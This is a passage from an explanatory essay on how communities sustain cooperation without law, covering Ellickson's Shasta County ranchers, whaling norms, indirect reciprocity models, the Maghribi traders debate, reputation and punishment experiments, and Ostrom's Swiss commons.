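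Neighbours keep a rough mental account of who owes whom. It covers water, brush fires, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department as well as cattle, so a rancher whose cows often stray can make up for it elsewhere. They prefer to settle debts in kind. If your goat eats your neighbour's tomatoes, you help to replant them, because handing over cash would seem cold. In one case, cattle belonging to a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis ate six or seven tons of a neighbour's hay, worth $300 to $500. Ellis told the neighbour to take some hay from his barn. The neighbour refused, partly because he thought he would have more influence over Ellis if Ellis owed him something.

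Neighbours handle boundary fences in a similar way. In 1982 the materials alone cost about $2,000 a mile. According to a review of Ellickson's later book, *Order Without Law* (1991), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, neighbours usually share the materials and labour roughly in proportion to how many cattle each keeps near the fence, and they don't ask crop farmers to help pay to keep ranchers' animals out. The law sometimes lets a fence builder recover part of the cost from a neighbour, but most ranchers didn't know that.

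If someone lets the account get too far out of balance, the neighbours first gossip about them. This is usually enough, especially against families who have been there for generations and plan to stay. If it fails, a victim may drive the stray animals somewhere the owner will have trouble collecting them, or threaten to kill the animals. Six landowners volunteered that they had made such threats, and Ellickson identified two people who had shot cattle, which is a crime in California. One rancher said he had castrated a neighbour's bull after a law enforcement official promised to "have deaf ears". Ranchette owners sometimes complained to county officials instead. In most years nobody filed a lawsuit over damage by stray livestock.

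Only part of this is direct reciprocity. Gossip works through reputation and other people's disapproval, and some residents spoke of duty. One rancher who insisted on paying for a neighbour's ruined corn said he "felt responsible". Better evidence that future dealings matter is that ranchers who let their herds roam the mountains in summer were less careful about their neighbours than those who kept cattle behind fences. Ellickson suggests this was because the ranchers with roaming herds had simpler and shorter relationships with the people who came across their animals.

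The worst feud also involved two men who were about to leave. Doug Heinz, a ranchette owner, seized three of Ellis's cows and fed them for three months, then sued him for $750. Ellis countersued for more than $11,000. They settled when Ellis's insurer paid $400, but by then Heinz was petitioning the county to close the range. Heinz had been planning a house in town since before he sued, and moved there within days of losing the petition. Ellis, whose banks had begun to repossess his cattle, left about three months later and had his workers tear down three miles of roadside fence as he went. Tearing down the fence looks like a last-round move, made when he no longer expected to deal with his neighbours. His approaching departure explains the rest of his behaviour less well, because he had been letting his herds loose for years before his money ran out.

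### What the ranchers believed about the law

Although ranchers ignored the law on stray cattle, they fought hard to keep the range open. They told Ellickson that in open range "the motorist buys the cow", meaning that a driver who hits an animal must compensate its owner. They were wrong, and closing the range has almost no effect on who pays after a collision. According to Astral Codex Ten, ranchers in such cases either settled or lost. One couple had to come up with $100,000 because they were underinsured.

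Ellickson's explanation is that open range symbolised the ranchers' standing in a county filling up with newcomers. The mistake survived because it rarely cost anyone much. It also shows that residents did not need to know their legal rights accurately to behave well over stray cattle. Still, beliefs about the law changed what some people did. After a closure, ranchers who ran unfenced cattle gave up their grazing leases in the area, largely because they feared having to pay motorists.

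### Whether close-knit groups develop good rules

Under the folk theorem, wasteful and one-sided arrangements can last, just as good ones can. *A Hypothesis of Wealth Maximizing Norms* (Ellickson, 1989) makes the bolder prediction that close-knit groups will tend to develop norms that make their members as well off as possible in total. Ellickson calls a group close-knit when its members have continuing relationships that give each of them enough power and information to exercise informal control over the others. He limits the claim to "workaday affairs", where members can already hold and trade property safely, and leaves out norms of charity.

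Shasta County may not fit the definition. Yngvesson points out in *Beastly Neighbors* that ranchers had old ties to one another and to county officials, which the ranchette owners lacked. Most of Ellis's neighbours on the ranchettes had put up with his cattle or paid to fence them out. If power was that unequal, the folk theorem gives reason to expect norms that favoured the stronger side.

Nineteenth-century whalers, a second case, needed a rule for who owned a whale that one ship harpooned and another killed. Where they hunted right whales, which swim weakly, a ship owned a whale only as long as the whale was attached to the ship or its boat. Sperm whales often break free, so the first ship to harpoon one kept its claim as long as it stayed in pursuit. Each rule suited the species it covered and avoided wasteful races. But the whalers never limited the total catch, and they hunted one species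 after another almost to extinction.

In *The Irrelevance of Law*, published in Reason, the economist David Friedman asks how such efficient norms arise when nobody designed them. Competition between whole societies would take centuries to produce them, and whalers seem to have adjusted their rules much faster. He suggests that efficient norms start in very small groups, which prosper, attract recruits and are imitated. Two captains gain by agreeing on how to divide a disputed whale, even if no other captain joins them, but if they agree to spare whales, they merely leave them for everyone else. If so, a norm that helps only when everyone follows it will not arise, however valuable it would be. Friedman offers this as a conjecture, but it explains why whalers agreed on how to divide whales and failed to agree to spare them. Caplan (1992) considers the lack of a theory of how good norms drive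 out bad ones to be the book's only weakness.

Norms that serve a group's members can also harm other people. Ellickson accepts this and gives his own colleagues as an example. Professors routinely broke copyright law by copying articles for their classes, but they did not copy large parts of books. Academic authors earn royalties on books but hardly anything on articles, so the norm protected fellow professors and left publishers to bear the loss.

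Eric Posner, a legal scholar, doubts that norms are reliably efficient even for a group's own members. In *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* (1996) he argues that groups often lack the information to form efficient norms, that members act strategically, and that norms adapt slowly because nobody has the authority to change them. Whaling norms may have adapted too slowly. All five American court cases over who owned a whale involved animals from the Sea of Okhotsk, where ships hunted bowheads, and Ellickson speculates that crews used to sperm whales had trouble switching rules. He also suggests that some whalers cheated because the industry was in decline and they expected their last seasons soon.

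Nobody has measured the benefits and drawbacks of alternative norms well enough to settle the matter. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer notes that it is easy to argue in a circle by inferring what a group's members value from its norms, then concluding that the norms give them what they value. The hypothesis is more convincing as an account of the direction in which norms tend to change when members can see how a bad rule harms them than as a claim that any particular norm is the best available.

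### The courts in the background

Despite its title, Ellickson's *Order without Law* assumes some law. Yngvesson notes that, according to Ellickson, a close-knit group always has underlying rules, "legal or otherwise", that secure its members' basic rights. Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, goes further. He argues that although the ranchers managed without lawyers, law was present throughout, because it defined who owned the land, where one ranch ended and what a grazing lease allowed.

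The dispute over Ellis supports this criticism. Neither gossip nor a complaint to the cattlemen's association changed his behavior. He fenced the road only after the local county supervisor threatened to support closing the range, and his creditors finally ended his ranching there. Ranchers who prided themselves on settling their own problems still called officials when thieves took their animals.

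But the threat of a lawsuit cannot have been what enforced the neighbours' norms, because the norms differed from the law. In open range, most victims had no legal claim to the compensation they were owed by custom, and neighbours tolerated killing cattle when the law did not. Shasta County therefore shows that neighbours can settle many small disputes on their own terms. It is poor evidence against Hobbes, who asked what would happen if nobody's land or life was secure to begin with.

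### Lasting ties, visible conduct and no easy exit

The threat of withdrawal keeps people honest only if they expect to go on needing each other. The people who returned the lost wallets had little reason to expect any dealings with the owners, so the threat doesn't explain why they returned them.

The other party must also be able to notice a defection. If δ is again 0.9, the players can expect nine more rounds after this one. Defecting gains a player 1 now and, if the partner notices, loses 1 in each of those nine rounds. A player therefore gains nothing on average by defecting if the chance of being noticed is at least one in nine. If δ is only 0.5, the players can expect just one more round, and defecting is the better choice unless the partner is certain to notice. Brands make it easy to trace trespassing cattle to their owner, and a neighbour who expects to be around for another thirty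 years need not catch every trespass.

Finally, a cheat must not be able to find new partners too easily. Someone who defects and immediately finds a new, unsuspecting partner earns 3 every round instead of 2, and no value of δ makes honesty the better choice. If the cheat has to spend one round earning 1 before finding the next partner, the average falls to 2 and the advantage disappears. With two such rounds, the average falls to 1.67. A rancher whose family has grazed the same hills for generations would lose far more than two rounds by starting again elsewhere, while a trader who deals with strangers may lose nothing unless they have heard how the trader treated the last customer.

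## The view that people obey to protect their reputation

A trader who never sees the same customer twice still has a reason to be honest if future customers will hear how he treated earlier ones. This is an example of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those they know have helped others. The biologist Richard Alexander, who coined the term, thought human moral systems were built on it. If he was right, people can cooperate on a much larger scale than the neighbours in Shasta County, but only if news of their behaviour reaches people who did not see it.

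### Image scoring

Theorists usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. In each round, a donor can give up an amount c (say 1) to give a recipient a larger amount b (say 3). If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. The players then find new partners, so the recipient can never return the favour.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave every player a public "image score", which started at zero, rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when they refused. Each player had a fixed threshold and helped only recipients whose score reached it. In one simulation, 100 players began with random thresholds and had an average of 2.5 meetings each before leaving offspring in proportion to their earnings. After 166 generations, everyone had a threshold of zero, which meant they helped strangers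 with no record and anyone who had helped at least as often as refused.

A simpler version, in which only a player's last decision as donor counts, gives an exact condition. Players are equally likely to be donor or recipient, so on average they are recipients once between one decision as donor and the next. Refusing saves c now. If other players help only those with a good record, it also loses b at that one turn, provided the donor knows about the refusal. Let q be the probability of knowing a partner's record. Helping is then worthwhile if

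q × b > c, or q > c/b

With c at 1 and b at 3, players must know their partner's record in more than a third of meetings. Nowak and Sigmund calculate that the average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 2 if players know every record and 5 if they know half.

When the simulation allowed occasional mutations, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. In a population where everyone helps, players who help indiscriminately do as well as those who check records, so their numbers can grow by chance. Defectors then exploit the indiscriminate helpers and take over, until players who refuse to help defectors displace them.

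### The price of refusing a cheat

Cooperation therefore depends on players who refuse to help defectors, but under image scoring, refusing lowers their own scores. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all start with good records and only each player's last decision counts. Ben refuses to help Cara. Ann then has a chance to help Ben, and after that Cara has a chance to help Ann.

| | Image scoring | Standing |
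|---|---|---|
| Ben refuses Cara | Ben becomes bad | Ben becomes bad |
| Ann refuses Ben | Ann becomes bad | Ann stays good |
| Cara meets Ann | Cara refuses and becomes bad | Cara helps and stays good |

Under image scoring, Ann saves 1 by refusing to help Ben but loses 3 when Cara refuses to help her, so she would do better to help him. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody refuses Ben, so he loses nothing by having refused Cara.

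The economist Robert Sugden had already described a rule without this flaw in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). Under his rule, called standing, people lose their good standing only if they refuse to help someone who is in good standing. Ann's refusal is justified, so Cara still helps her.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later considered every way of labelling donors good or bad based on the donor's current label, the recipient's label and whether the donor helped. These three facts combine in eight ways, which gives 256 possible rules for judging people. Pairing each of these with each of the 16 possible rules for deciding whom to help gives 4,096 combinations. Only eight of them can keep cooperation stable, according to *Exploring norms indispensable for both emergence and maintenance of cooperation*.

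*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) lists four principles that these "leading eight" norms share. Good people help good people and stay good by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person can refuse to help a bad one without becoming bad. A bad person can become good again by helping a good one. The norms differ on other questions, such as how to judge a good person who helps a bad one. Under "simple standing", Ann would keep her good name if she helped Ben, while under "stern judging" she would lose it.

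If mistakes are extremely rare, all eight norms are stable whenever b is greater than c. If mistakes are more frequent, b must be larger relative to c. Suppose people assign the wrong label 10 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of attempts to help fail, and 10 per cent of refusals are mistaken for help. For simple standing and stern judging, the formula derived by Glynatsi and colleagues then requires b to be more than 1/(0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.54, times c.

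That is a modest requirement, but the calculation assumes that everyone always agrees about who is good. An onlooker who sees Ann refuse to help Ben, but missed what Ben did to Cara, will think badly of Ann and refuse to help her. People who still think well of Ann will then condemn the onlooker. Such disagreements can spread until the norms fail, a problem that *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* examines. A possible solution, proposed in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, is to replace the labels "good" and "bad" with graded scores, so that one disputed act matters less.

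Real people do not seem to follow the leading eight closely. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes an experiment in which Swiss students, playing under pseudonyms, could pay 2 francs to give another student 4. In seven of the eight groups, the students who received money had higher average image scores than those who didn't. A later experiment included a player with secret instructions always to refuse. Students who refused to help this player were justified, but others then refused them almost as often as image scoring predicts and much more often than standing predicts. Milinski suggests that standing requires too much information. To judge whether a refusal was justified, one has to know how the person who was refused had treated someone else, and perhaps whether that was justified too. An image score is a running total, so it is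 still useful when a few entries are missing.

Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked people to judge everyday scenarios and found that they rated justified refusals to help as neither good nor bad. People who shun a cheat may therefore gain no credit for it and may even lose some, so the theory does not fully explain why they do it.

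### Who has to find out

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out what purely selfish players need to know in a version of the donation game where no pair meets twice and each player alternates between donor and recipient. A later section covers the paper's experiments on gossip among LLM agents.

| Who learns what the donor did | Can selfish players sustain cooperation? |
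|---|---|
| Only the donor and the recipient | No |
| Everyone, from a public record | Yes, if δ is at least c/b |
| Everyone, from the recipient's public message | Yes, if δ is at least c/b and players can rely on the messages |

Here δ is the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff. Someone who helps gives up c now and receives b one round later, which is worth δb now, so helping is worthwhile if δb is at least c. If c is 1 and b is 3, δ must be at least one third. Even with perfect records, cooperation breaks down if the players know which round is the last, for the same reason as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation may also never start, because nobody gains from a good record if others ignore it.

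Other people don't always have to find out who cheated for cooperation to last. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium in a small community whose members see only their own dealings. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone else, so cheating spreads until it reaches the person who began it. Fear of starting this keeps people honest, but a single mistake can destroy trust throughout the community.

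### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case involves the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant who shipped goods overseas depended on an agent to sell them, and the agent could steal the goods or lie about the price. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the merchants formed a "coalition" whose members shared news about agents and all refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

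Greif later explained why a merchant who had lost nothing would join such a boycott. An agent whom nobody else will employ has little future business to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest. Shunning the cheat is therefore in each merchant's own interest, which avoids the problem that Ann faces under image scoring.

The evidence comes mainly from letters that survived in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. One concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem who was accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily then cancelled their dealings with him.

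Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue from the same letters that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents. In their reading, Abūn's accusers had brought the matter before a court, and the damage to his reputation only added to the legal sanctions. They accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates and that this helped enforce agreements.

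Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that the "court" in Abūn's letter is a *majlis*, meaning any place where people gather, and that a court of law would have been called a *beit-din*. Abūn also complained that no one had been repudiated as much as he had. By Greif's count, the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite mention only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. In an earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, Greif calculated that legal activity of any kind made up less than 1 per cent of the documents' content.

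Edwards and Ogilvie object that the surviving documents are a biased sample. The objection is reasonable, since merchants' letters probably contain more gossip than litigation, but the same bias makes it hard to show that the courts mattered more. Greif writes in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that in 2008 his critics called the legal system the main enforcement mechanism, but by 2012 they thought the evidence too thin to judge its relative importance. He says he always accepted that the traders used courts, partly because courts made misconduct public. In a book based on the same archive, Goldberg (2012) describes merchants using both gossip and the law. Abūn's letters are good evidence that an accused agent could lose the business of people he had never wronged, but they don't show how many other agents stayed honest for fear of the same treatment.

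### Diamond dealers and the law merchant

The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described a modern counterpart, New York's diamond dealers, in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Dealers agreed to sales of valuable stones with a handshake and the Yiddish words *mazel und broche*, "luck and blessing". Members of the Diamond Dealers Club had to take disputes to the club's own arbitrators. The club kept a dispute secret unless the losing party failed to pay, in which case it posted the member's name in the clubroom and told diamond exchanges in other countries.

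A dealer whom nobody trusts soon goes out of business, so this publicity was a severe threat. But the club, like FIFA, was also partly a central enforcer, because it could fine, suspend and expel members, and state courts would enforce its arbitrators' awards. The case suggests that an industry can manage with few lawsuits, but it is weaker evidence that reputation alone is enough.

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast asked whether a judge with no power to punish could keep traders honest. Their model was inspired by the medieval fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant cities met, and by the "law merchant", the commercial customs that merchants were thought to have enforced among themselves. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge a small fee to learn whether the other has ever failed to pay damages. A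 trader who is then cheated can complain, and the judge awards damages. The judge can't force the cheat to pay, but records any failure to do so.

The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma show how this works. Suppose the fee is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, so traders expect nine more rounds. A trader with a clean record earns 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 a round. A trader with unpaid damages finds no honest partners and earns 1. Over nine rounds the difference is 8.1, so a cheat will pay any award smaller than that. Cheating gains 1, so an award of 2, for example, is enough to make it unprofitable.

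Traders might skip the check to save the fee and rely on others to do it. In the model, they can complain only if they paid the fee, so anyone who skips the check can be cheated safely. The judge must also be honest, and the main safeguard against bribery is the income the judge would lose if traders stopped coming.

The real fairs may not have worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie argue in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012) that public authorities, including the counts of Champagne, provided the courts and enforced the contracts. If so, the fairs are an example of central enforcement. The model still explains how a shared record can replace force, and why relying on one record-keeper may take less effort than having every trader keep track of all the others.

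### A sign-up sheet in California

Laboratory experiments show more directly that people behave better when their reputation is at stake. Reputation also lets group members single out a free rider by refusing to help that person in other dealings. In one experiment that Milinski reviews, groups of six alternated between a public goods game and a donation game, and each player kept the same pseudonym in both. Players who had not contributed to the group received less help in the next donation round, and contributions stayed high. Contributions collapsed when the players learned after round 16 that there would be no more donation rounds.

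Erez Yoeli and co-authors tested the idea outside the laboratory in *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2013). A Californian electricity company wanted customers to accept a device that let it turn down their air conditioners when demand was very high, to help prevent blackouts. Customers benefit from a reliable supply whether or not they accept the device, so volunteering is a public goods game.

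The researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas of housing developments with about 2,400 residents. On some sheets residents wrote their name and unit number, so neighbours could see who had volunteered, and on others they wrote only a code. Asking for names tripled participation, an effect more than four times that of the $25 the company had previously offered. Asking for names had less effect on renters, who were likely to move away sooner, and more effect in apartment buildings, where residents were more likely to run into each other.

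These differences are consistent with a concern for reputation. But neighbours also meet repeatedly, so some may have signed to stay on good terms with particular people or to avoid disapproving looks. A wish to look honest also can't easily explain why people returned the lost wallets when nobody was watching.

### False gossip

*Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* points out that in most models of reputation, people tell the truth about each other, although real people often have reasons to lie. A merchant, for example, may want to ruin a competitor. In *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022) simulated agents who gossiped about their previous partner to their current one. When the agents met at random, truthful gossip produced about as much cooperation as first-hand experience alone. When they always claimed that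 their last partner had defected, cooperation fell sharply. It also fell when they told the truth but passed on only bad news.

The simulated agents believed everything they heard, so the results probably exaggerate the danger. In an experiment by Fehr and Sutter that Testori and colleagues review, 75 per cent of gossip was truthful, 7 per cent was false and the rest was unclear. But the participants had nothing to gain by lying. In an experiment by Peters and Fonseca, people lied twice as often when they were competing with each other, though mostly by exaggerating in ways that helped the listener.

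People can protect themselves by comparing several accounts, but an accusation can do lasting harm even after the accused has answered it. Greif quotes Goldberg's conclusion that Abūn cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

### Groups too large for news to travel

Nowak and Sigmund also ran simulations in which an average of ten onlookers saw each decision. Over time, players with cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. As the group grows, a smaller share of its members sees each act, so q is more likely to fall below c/b. Language can raise q because one witness can tell many people, and written records and online reviews can also spread the information.

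People in large joint projects also have to decide whether to contribute alongside several others with different reputations. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, extended the leading eight to public goods games with three or four players. Under the most robust norms, good players contribute when all the others are good but withhold when even one is bad. Good players following that rule would withhold more often in larger groups. If one person in twenty has a bad reputation, a member of a group of three will have at least one bad partner about 10 per cent of the time, and a member of a group of ten about 37 per cent of the time. Under some of the norms, once too many people have bad reputations, those who want to recover can't find enough good partners, and almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation.

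### Cheap new names

A bad reputation doesn't deter someone who can easily escape it. In the donation game, a player who takes a new name after every refusal never gives up the 1 unit that donating requires, always looks like a newcomer who has refused no one, and gets 3 units whenever it is their turn to receive.

People behave differently when their reputation won't carry over to later interactions. In another experiment that Milinski describes, each player had two pseudonyms for the public goods game, only one of which also identified them in a later donation game. Players contributed much more under the pseudonym they kept for the donation game.

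In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the problem of cheats who escape a bad reputation by changing their names. A community can defend itself by treating newcomers as if they had a bad record until they prove themselves. In the donation game, nobody would help newcomers until they had helped someone in good standing. A cheat then gains nothing by changing names, but honest newcomers go without help they would otherwise have received. Friedman and Resnick showed that when people can change names freely, no other arrangement can produce substantially more cooperation than this one.

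Communities can do better if they make names harder to replace. One way is to charge an entry fee, though this may keep out honest people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick propose instead that a trusted body issue each person a single free pseudonym that can never be exchanged for another. With suitable cryptography, even the issuer would not know which pseudonym belonged to whom.

Resnick and other colleagues later measured what newcomers lose in practice, in *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006). An established seller of vintage postcards offered matched lots on eBay, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers paid about 8 per cent more for the lots under his usual name.

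## The view that groups punish rule-breakers and reward belonging

A bad reputation hurts a cheat only if other people act on it. Under image scoring, a person can do better by helping a cheat than by turning him away, so it is unclear why anyone would refuse. One influential group of scholars argues that many people act without considering what they will gain, and will even pay to punish rule-breakers they will never meet again.

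These scholars call the trait strong reciprocity. The best known are the economists Ernst Fehr, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich, and the ecologist Peter Richerson. Gintis, Bowles and colleagues, in *Explaining altruistic behavior in humans* (2003), define it as a predisposition to cooperate and to punish people who break the norms of cooperation, even when the punisher is unlikely to make up the loss. Direct and indirect reciprocity, by contrast, eventually benefit the helper. Fehr and Henrich attribute strong reciprocity only to "a substantial fraction of people", so the theory allows that many others are selfish.

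During the fuel shortage of 1979, American drivers fought with people who pushed into queues at petrol stations, and someone shot one queue-jumper dead. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, use the case to show how anger can deter rule-breaking. A calculating driver would let a stranger push in, because a fight is dangerous and the two will probably never meet again. But if drivers expect others to lose their tempers, most will wait their turn.

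### Paying to punish strangers

In an experiment published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter set up a game in which no one could expect to gain by punishing others. In it, 240 students played the public goods game with the same group size and payoffs as in Gächter's example. They played six rounds of the ordinary game and six rounds with a second stage, in which they saw what the others in their group had contributed and could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from any of them. The students were anonymous, and no two were ever in the same group twice.

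If all players in this game were selfish, nobody would pay to punish and, knowing this, nobody would contribute. In the last round without punishment, 59 per cent of the students contributed nothing, while in the last round with punishment, 78 per cent contributed at least 15 of their 20 units. About 84 per cent punished somebody at least once, and in about three-quarters of cases an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Sigmund points out in *Punish or perish?* (2007) that a free rider who reformed after a fine could benefit only people the punisher would never play with.

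An earlier experiment with 112 students, described in Fehr and Gächter's 1999 paper, compared groups whose members changed every round with groups that stayed together for ten rounds.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
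| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings to fines. By the last round, 82.5 per cent of players in these groups contributed everything they had. In the changing groups, contributions were still scattered between 0 and 20 tokens at the end. Fines seem to have enforced a standard much better when the same people had time to settle on one.

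A common objection to strong reciprocity is that our ancestors lived in small bands and almost always dealt with people they would meet again, so people may punish strangers in a laboratory because they instinctively treat everyone as a neighbour. Gintis and colleagues reject this explanation because players do treat strangers differently. In the table, players contributed about half as much in changing groups as in fixed ones, even when nobody could punish. But a person can notice that a situation is unusual and still get angry out of habit, so the reply weakens the objection but doesn't refute it.

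Sigmund notes that players' average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment, because of the fines and the fees for imposing them. The experiment may have been too short to show the benefits of punishment. When Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton ran the game for 50 rounds in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), groups that could punish ended up earning more than groups that could not, because the threat soon kept players cooperating and they seldom had to carry it out.

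Students in rich countries are an unusual sample for drawing conclusions about human nature. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* extended the research to 15 diverse populations. People in all 15 were willing to some degree to pay to punish unequal behaviour, but how much they punished varied substantially. Populations that punished more were also more altruistic.

### Who pays for the punishing

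If punishment keeps everyone contributing, every member of the group benefits, including those who don't help to punish. A second-order free rider contributes but leaves the punishing to others, and so avoids the fees that punishers pay. *When Punishment Pays* describes this as replacing one puzzle about cooperation with "a new conundrum".

Sigmund explains how this could destroy cooperation. Suppose everyone in a population contributes and punishes. Defectors can't spread, because everyone fines them. People who contribute without punishing do as well as punishers when there is nobody to punish, and slightly better when a defector appears. Their numbers grow until there are too few punishers to deter defectors, who then take over. Punishers also have trouble getting started, since a lone punisher among defectors has to fine everyone and goes broke.

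In *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003), Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson argued that competition between groups can solve the first of these problems. Contributors give up the same amount however many defectors there are, but punishers give up less when there are fewer defectors to punish. When defectors are rare, second-order free riders therefore have almost no advantage over punishers, and even weak competition between groups can keep punishers common. In their model, groups with more cooperators tend to win conflicts with other groups, whose members then adopt the winners' behavior. Cooperation survived in much larger groups when the model included punishers.

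This process, called cultural group selection, spreads customs, so the members of losing groups need not die. *Model 11*, a tutorial that rebuilds the 2003 model, explains that they can disband and join the winners, and that cooperative societies may also spread their customs by attracting migrants. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach observed similar migration in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006). Their participants chose each round between a group whose members could fine one another and a group without fines. Most started in the group without fines, but almost all eventually moved to the group with fines, where contributions were close to the maximum. Researchers have since repeated the experiment in several laboratories, and *Examining how cooperation benefits from peer-punishment* reports that the results support the role of peer sanctions.

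Conformity could also help sustain punishment. Henrich and Boyd (2001) start from the finding that repeated dealings alone are unlikely to sustain cooperation among more than about ten unrelated people. They suppose that people punish defectors, punish those who fail to punish defectors, and so on. Each further level of punishment is needed less often than the last, so skipping it saves less. At some level, a slight tendency to copy the majority outweighs the saving. People then keep punishing at that level, which sustains the levels below it. Sigmund doubts that people punish non-punishers, because experiments had failed to show it, and adds that conformity makes it harder for punishers to spread when they are rare.

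Other researchers think punishers may benefit from punishing. Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, suggest that punishing could show that a person would make a good ally or mate. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that modest punishment can prompt enough cooperation from others to evolve without competition between groups. If these researchers are right, punishers are less altruistic than they look, though people who punish today could feel the same anger either way. Elster (2005) sees some support in Fehr's research for a "warm glow", meaning that people act this way partly because it feels good.

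Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, found that people inclined to free ride on contributions punished much as conditional cooperators did. Willingness to enforce a rule therefore seems to be separate from willingness to follow it. This challenges another assumption the theory tends to make, that the punishers are the group's most loyal cooperators.

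### Punishment can keep any rule in place

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that the same mechanism can support rules that help nobody. Imagine ten households that must each burn two sacks of grain at an annual festival. If one refuses, each of the other nine spends half a sack's worth of effort to destroy one of the refuser's sacks. They do the same to any household that won't join in the punishment.

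A household that skips the festival saves two sacks of grain but loses nine. One that attends but refuses to punish a neighbour saves half a sack but loses at least eight. No household gains by being the only one to break the custom, so the custom is an equilibrium. The same would be true if the grain were stored against famine, because the equilibrium depends only on the punishment for disobeying being greater than the burden of obeying.

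*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tested this idea with a public goods game in which contributing did not benefit the group. In one version, each of the four members received 0.2 for every unit contributed, so contributing destroyed a fifth of the money. In another, each received 0.25, so the group only broke even. Players who could punish contributed 3.4 units per round in the wasteful version, compared with 0.7 without punishment, and 5.6 in the break-even version, compared with 1.6. As in games with useful projects, high contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it.

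Competition between groups should in principle weed out wasteful customs, but very slowly. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often groups broke up, and concluded that a beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Such customs can spread faster through imitation and migration. Still, peer punishment is a much better explanation of why people obey rules than of why a group would have good ones.

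### Cows on a Swiss alp

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of villagers who had managed shared resources for centuries under rules they had agreed on, without state control or private ownership. Many people had concluded that only those two arrangements could save shared resources after the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will each add animals until they ruin it.

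The anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Families owned their own fields and hay meadows but shared the high summer pastures, the forests and the irrigation channels. In 1483 residents signed an agreement to regulate the shared lands through an association. Outsiders who bought land in the village gained no right to use them.

The most important rule, recorded in 1517, barred citizens from sending more cows to the alp than they could feed through the winter. It limited the herd to roughly what the valley's hay could support, and it was easy to check because barns and cows are hard to hide. An official counted the cows when they went up, fined anyone who exceeded the limit and kept half of each fine. This gave him a personal reason to catch offenders, which solved the problem of second-order free riding in his case. The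 number of cows a family sent up also determined its share of the cheese at the end of the summer.

In other places the users watched each other with almost no extra effort. Farmers on the canals around Valencia took water in turn, so the next farmer was already there waiting and wanted the one before him to finish on time. In some Japanese villages, patrolling "detectives" could demand money and sake from anyone they caught taking grass or wood out of season. Serious or repeated offences brought heavier penalties, and as a last resort the village stopped dealing with the offender's household.

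Ostrom thought it mattered that penalties started small. Someone who breaks a rule in a desperate year may resent a heavy fine and stop cooperating altogether. A small fine shows him that people noticed. It also reassures everyone else that others are keeping the rule, which matters to people who obey only if others do. She found eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share.

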